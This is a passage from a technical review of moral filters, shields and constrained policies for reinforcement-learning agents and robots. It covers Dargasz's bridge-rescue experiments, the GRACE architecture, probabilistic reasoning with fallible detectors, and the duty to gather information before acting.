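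The main test used a seven-by-seven grid, and a judge taught the agent to rank rescuing people from the water above not pushing anyone in. For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent by reward alone, with moral rewards large enough that the policy with the highest reward was also the morally best one. The last two rows of the table come from a version with chance events, in which a collision pushes someone into the water with probability 0.5 and a person in the water may drown at each step. Every run in those two rows began with the dilemma. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

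| Agent and setting | Runs with someone in the water | Rescues | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-based, no chance events | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Reward-based, no chance events | 874 | 874 | 0 |
| Reason-based, 10% risk of drowning per step | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
| Reason-based, 30% risk of drowning per step | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |

The reason-based agent did what the judge had taught it. It always delivered the parcel, rescued everyone who fell in, and pushed people only in the 44 runs where it detected a conflict. But these pushes were unnecessary, since the reward-based agent waited one step for the person on the bridge to move on and still reached the swimmer in time. The reward-based agent also rescued more people because it had learned where they fall in and waited there.

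The judge's ranking did not change with the probabilities. At a 10% risk of drowning per step, waiting one step would have meant about 76 fewer rescues out of 761 and avoided most of the 456 pushes, if the bridge cleared as quickly as before. At 30%, it would have meant about 124 fewer rescues. Dargasz replies that the judge did not know these probabilities, so ranking rescue first was arguably sound. This is a fair defence of the judge, but it does not help the people on the bridge. Dargasz accepts that results like those in the last row may provoke resentment, and asks whether the judge should revise the ranking after seeing them.

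The reward-based method also has weaknesses. When people began falling in at a different place, the reward-based agent rescued someone in only 61 of 791 runs, and Dargasz had to recalculate the moral rewards and retrain it completely. The reason-based agent also failed at first, with 99 rescues in 396 runs, but it needed only a new rescue network. On a larger grid with three bridges, calculating the moral rewards did not finish within two hours, while the reason-based agent still performed well.

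In another test, someone stood permanently on one of two bridges. An agent that had learned its delivery route without the filter planned to cross that bridge. Once the filter was turned on, it kept trying to cross there and never delivered the parcel. An agent trained with the filter on took the other bridge and delivered the parcel every time. "Filter first, then choose" therefore has to apply during training as well.

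In the second test, Dargasz moved the stationary person to the other bridge without retraining the networks. The agent pushed people off in 438 of 1,000 runs and detected no moral conflict in any of them. It knew that someone was on the bridge and that it must not push anyone, but its network underestimated the risk in a situation that had not come up in training. The symbolic part of the filter worked, but its verdict was useless because the agent misjudged what its own action would do.

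### GRACE and the probability of complying

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) generalises the design to agents of almost any kind, including chatbots. GRACE has three parts. A Moral Module uses default rules to derive the permitted types of action from observed facts. A Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, proposes a single action. A Guard blocks that action if it does not belong to a permitted type.

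Their example is a hypothetical therapy assistant with one rule that protects private data and a higher-ranked rule that respects a patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The location is private, so the privacy rule applies and the assistant does nothing. A human adviser objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the assistant learns a rule to do so that outranks the privacy rule. The next time, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. Nobody has ranked the new rule against the one about the patient's wishes, so the Moral Module permits both reporting and staying silent, and the Decision-Making Module has to choose.

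At this point GRACE lets probability in. The Decision-Making Module may estimate how likely it is that the patient will come to harm or that an intervention would succeed. It may also estimate the probability that an action a will fall under a permitted type,

P(a complies with the permitted types | state s),

and weigh this against its progress towards its goal. The Guard's check may likewise be "probabilistic at best".

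This deals with uncertainty about an action's outcome, such as whether a call to an emergency number will get through. It does not deal with uncertainty about which types of action are permitted, because the Moral Module has already determined that from its observations. The division of labour is also odd, because the module that Jahn and colleagues reserve for instrumental decisions has to estimate how likely the patient is to die, which is surely the most important moral question in the case.

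In January 2026, Dargasz released two programs that apply GRACE to reinforcement learning and to language models. Jahn and colleagues cite them as proofs of concept and leave measuring performance, reliability and explanation quality to later work.

### When the label is wrong

All these agents treat labels as plain facts in their reasoning. The 2024 shield adds the observed labels directly to its background facts. In Dargasz's tests, the simulator supplied the labels, so D was present exactly when someone was in the water, but a robot at a real river would need a detector.

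Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it raises an alarm in 90% of the cases where someone is drowning, and a specificity of 95%, so it stays quiet in 95% of the cases where nobody is. Suppose also that someone is drowning in 1% of the situations it checks. In 10,000 situations there are 100 drownings, of which the detector catches 90. In the other 9,900 it raises 495 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is correct is therefore

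90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 0.15.

The agent at the bridge nevertheless adds D to its facts and derives an obligation to rescue. If someone is on the bridge, the agent accepts a 50% chance of pushing that person into the river to rescue a swimmer who is probably not there. With a 10% risk of drowning per step, waiting one step would add at most 0.15 × 0.1, or about 1.5 percentage points, to the chance of a death.

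The same error rates can be good enough in other settings. Suppose the hospital installs a monitor with these rates. One call in ten is an emergency, so an alarm raises the probability of an emergency to 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67, and silence lowers it to 0.01 / 0.865 ≈ 0.012. Answering is better than charging when this probability is above 0.0625, so the robot should answer after an alarm and charge otherwise. A robot that treated the monitor's output as certain would do the same. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100 for missed emergencies plus 0.6 × 0.05 × 10 for false alarms about trivial tasks, or 1.3 in total, compared with 6 for answering every call without the monitor.

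So treating labels as true is harmless as long as each reading calls for the same action whether it is certain or only probable. Whether it does depends on the base rate and the stakes. If an unanswered emergency had a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the robot should answer even when the monitor is silent, because the probability of an emergency, 0.012, is above the new threshold of about 0.007. But a robot that read silence as "no emergency" would charge instead.

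### Filtering on a probability distribution

The most direct remedy is to keep a probability for each possible world state and to revise these probabilities after every action and observation. Engineers call the resulting distribution a belief state, b. If the agent performs option φ and then observes o, the new probability of world state ω′ is

b′(ω′) = c · P(o | ω′, φ) · Σ_ω P(ω′ | ω, φ) · b(ω),

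where c is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The sum predicts how the world may have changed, and the factor before it favours states in which the observation was likely. The filter can then compare the expected moral losses under b′.

At the bridge, an alarm multiplies the odds of a drowning by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. One alarm raises the probability from 1% to 15%, a second to 77% and a third to 98%. If the second reading is quiet, the probability falls back to about 2%. These figures assume that someone in the water stays there between readings and that the detector's errors are independent. The second assumption is doubtful, because a floating log that causes one false alarm will probably cause another. An agent that treats its label as certain has no reason to take another reading, because it expects to learn nothing from it.

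Updating takes computation, because the agent has to revise the probability of every state it cannot rule out. To do this, it needs the error rates of its sensors and the probabilities of all the changes in the world. It also needs the same loss table as before to compare losses.

Probabilistic shields need less. Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). The designer names the bad states, and a program calculates for each action the lowest probability of ending up in one, assuming that the agent acts as safely as it can afterwards. The shield then blocks the actions that are too risky. If the limit is fixed, say at 5%, it may block everything. In the version by Jansen and colleagues, the limit is relative. An action is allowed if

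δ · (its risk) ≤ (the lowest risk of any action),

for some δ between 0 and 1. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has something to do. But if one action carries no risk at all, every action with any risk fails. If the bad state is an unanswered emergency, answering has a risk of 0, so the robot would have to answer every call that might be an emergency, as with lexical weights. The calculation also takes the present state as known and the probabilities in the model as correct.

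Carr and colleagues' shields for partial observability avoid both assumptions. Their guarantee holds if the designer has correctly listed which changes and observations are possible. A fallible detector is of little use to such a shield because it sometimes misses a drowning and sometimes reports one that isn't happening, so both possibilities remain open after any reading. The same would be true of the monitor on the ward. An alarm would raise the probability of an emergency to 0.67 without ruling out a trivial task, so a rule based only on what is possible would give the same answer as before the alarm.

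### Limits on a whole policy

A designer can also constrain the entire policy instead of single actions. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) expresses the constraint in a logic for random processes, such as "with probability at least 0.85, the agent avoids the hazard until it reaches the goal". Like a risk budget, this limit covers everything the agent does from the start. The paper connects such constraints to obligations through a stit logic that ranks actions by expected value.

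Their algorithm looks for the policy with the most reward among those that satisfy the constraint:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies it.
2. In each state, calculate the probability of success for every available action, assuming that the agent follows its present policy afterwards.
3. Discard the actions whose probability of success is below the required level, λ.
4. Switch to the best remaining action if it brings more reward.
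5. Repeat until nothing changes.

Makarova and Abbas prove that the resulting policy satisfies the constraint and that changing its action in any single state would not improve it. Another policy may still be much better.

The first half of the proof appears to have a gap. The third step compares λ with the probability of success from each state, but the constraint applies to the probability from the initial state. Suppose a robot must reach its charger with probability at least 0.5, and the only corridor is open half the time. Beyond the corridor, a slow route always succeeds, while a quick route succeeds half the time and brings more reward. Taking the slow route gives a probability of 0.5 from the start, which just satisfies the constraint. At the fork, the quick route also has a probability of success of 0.5, so the algorithm accepts it, and the probability from the start falls to 0.25.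 Checking the probability from the initial state after each change would fix this but would require more computation.

The experiments used two problems, with four and six states, small enough for a brute-force search to find the best policy. The algorithm found that policy in the smaller problem but stopped at an inferior one in the larger, where adding random exploration helped only sometimes. For a constraint that included a hazard, the best setting reached the optimum in 42 of 100 runs. The method also requires the full Markov decision process as input and assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. To use it for the robot, a hospital would have to treat each belief state as a state, and there are infinitely many belief states.

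### Finding out before acting

Suppose the robot can ask the patient over an intercom what the task is, and the patient always replies truthfully. Asking delays help in an emergency, with a moral loss of 20, and causes no loss otherwise. Afterwards the robot knows the task and does what the principles require. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2, compared with 6 for answering at once and 10 for charging. Only paging a nearby nurse has a lower expected loss, at 1.4.

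None of the simple lifting rules would lead the robot to ask, because the principles permit asking only if the task is a medium one. The probability of that is 0.3, lower than the probability that answering (0.4) or charging (0.9) is permitted. Like drug B in Jackson's case, asking is sensible but probably not the best option given all the facts.

The benefit depends on the quality of the replies. Suppose that 90% of patients in an emergency cannot speak, and that 10% of the others do not reply because they are asleep. Silence then means an emergency with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5, so the robot should go. If all patients have instead learned to say "emergency", their replies do not help the robot identify the real emergencies. Baum, Hermanns and Speith withheld priorities from the robot because patients would be tempted to do this.

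| Replies | Expected loss of asking first | Expected loss of answering at once |
|---|---|---|
| Always truthful | 2 | 6 |
| Truthful, but some patients are silent | 2.6 | 6 |
| Always "emergency" | 8 | 6 |

In the last row the robot learns nothing and answers every call anyway, only later.

Asking is also a mistake when an emergency is likely enough. If an emergency has probability p and replies are truthful, asking has an expected loss of 20p and answering has the earlier expected loss of 10 × ⅔(1 − p), so asking is better than answering only when p is below 0.25. If each question also adds a loss of 1, because it takes time or wakes people, charging without asking is best when p is below 0.0125, and answering at once is best when p is above about 0.21. A designer could write this range into a subjective principle such as "if the chance of an emergency is between 1.25% and 21%, ask first."

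Whether the robot has a duty to ask depends on what permissibility is relative to. Holly Smith argues in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* (2014) that deontological theories that base duties on the agent's beliefs cannot properly require people to gather information first. The same problem arises for the ward robot. Suppose the rescue principle applies only when an emergency is at least 20% likely. A robot that does not ask sees a 10% chance, recharges and violates nothing. A robot that asks and hears of an emergency goes to the patient and also violates nothing. A robot that aims only to avoid violating evidence-relative principles therefore has no reason to ask, and it might even prefer to know less.

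The loss table avoids this because it measures each choice against what the principles require given the facts. By that standard, charging without asking has an expected loss of 10, and asking has an expected loss of 2. This is a strong reason to keep objective principles in a system that has to act on its evidence.

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Smith discusses a doctor who harms a premature baby with too much oxygen after failing to read a recent journal that would have warned against it. Smith separates the harmful treatment from the earlier failure to learn, which she calls a "benighting act". Likewise, a robot that ignores an emergency may have made the best choice on the evidence it had. If it could have asked and did not, its mistake was not asking, and a filter that checks only the final choice between answering and charging would miss that mistake.
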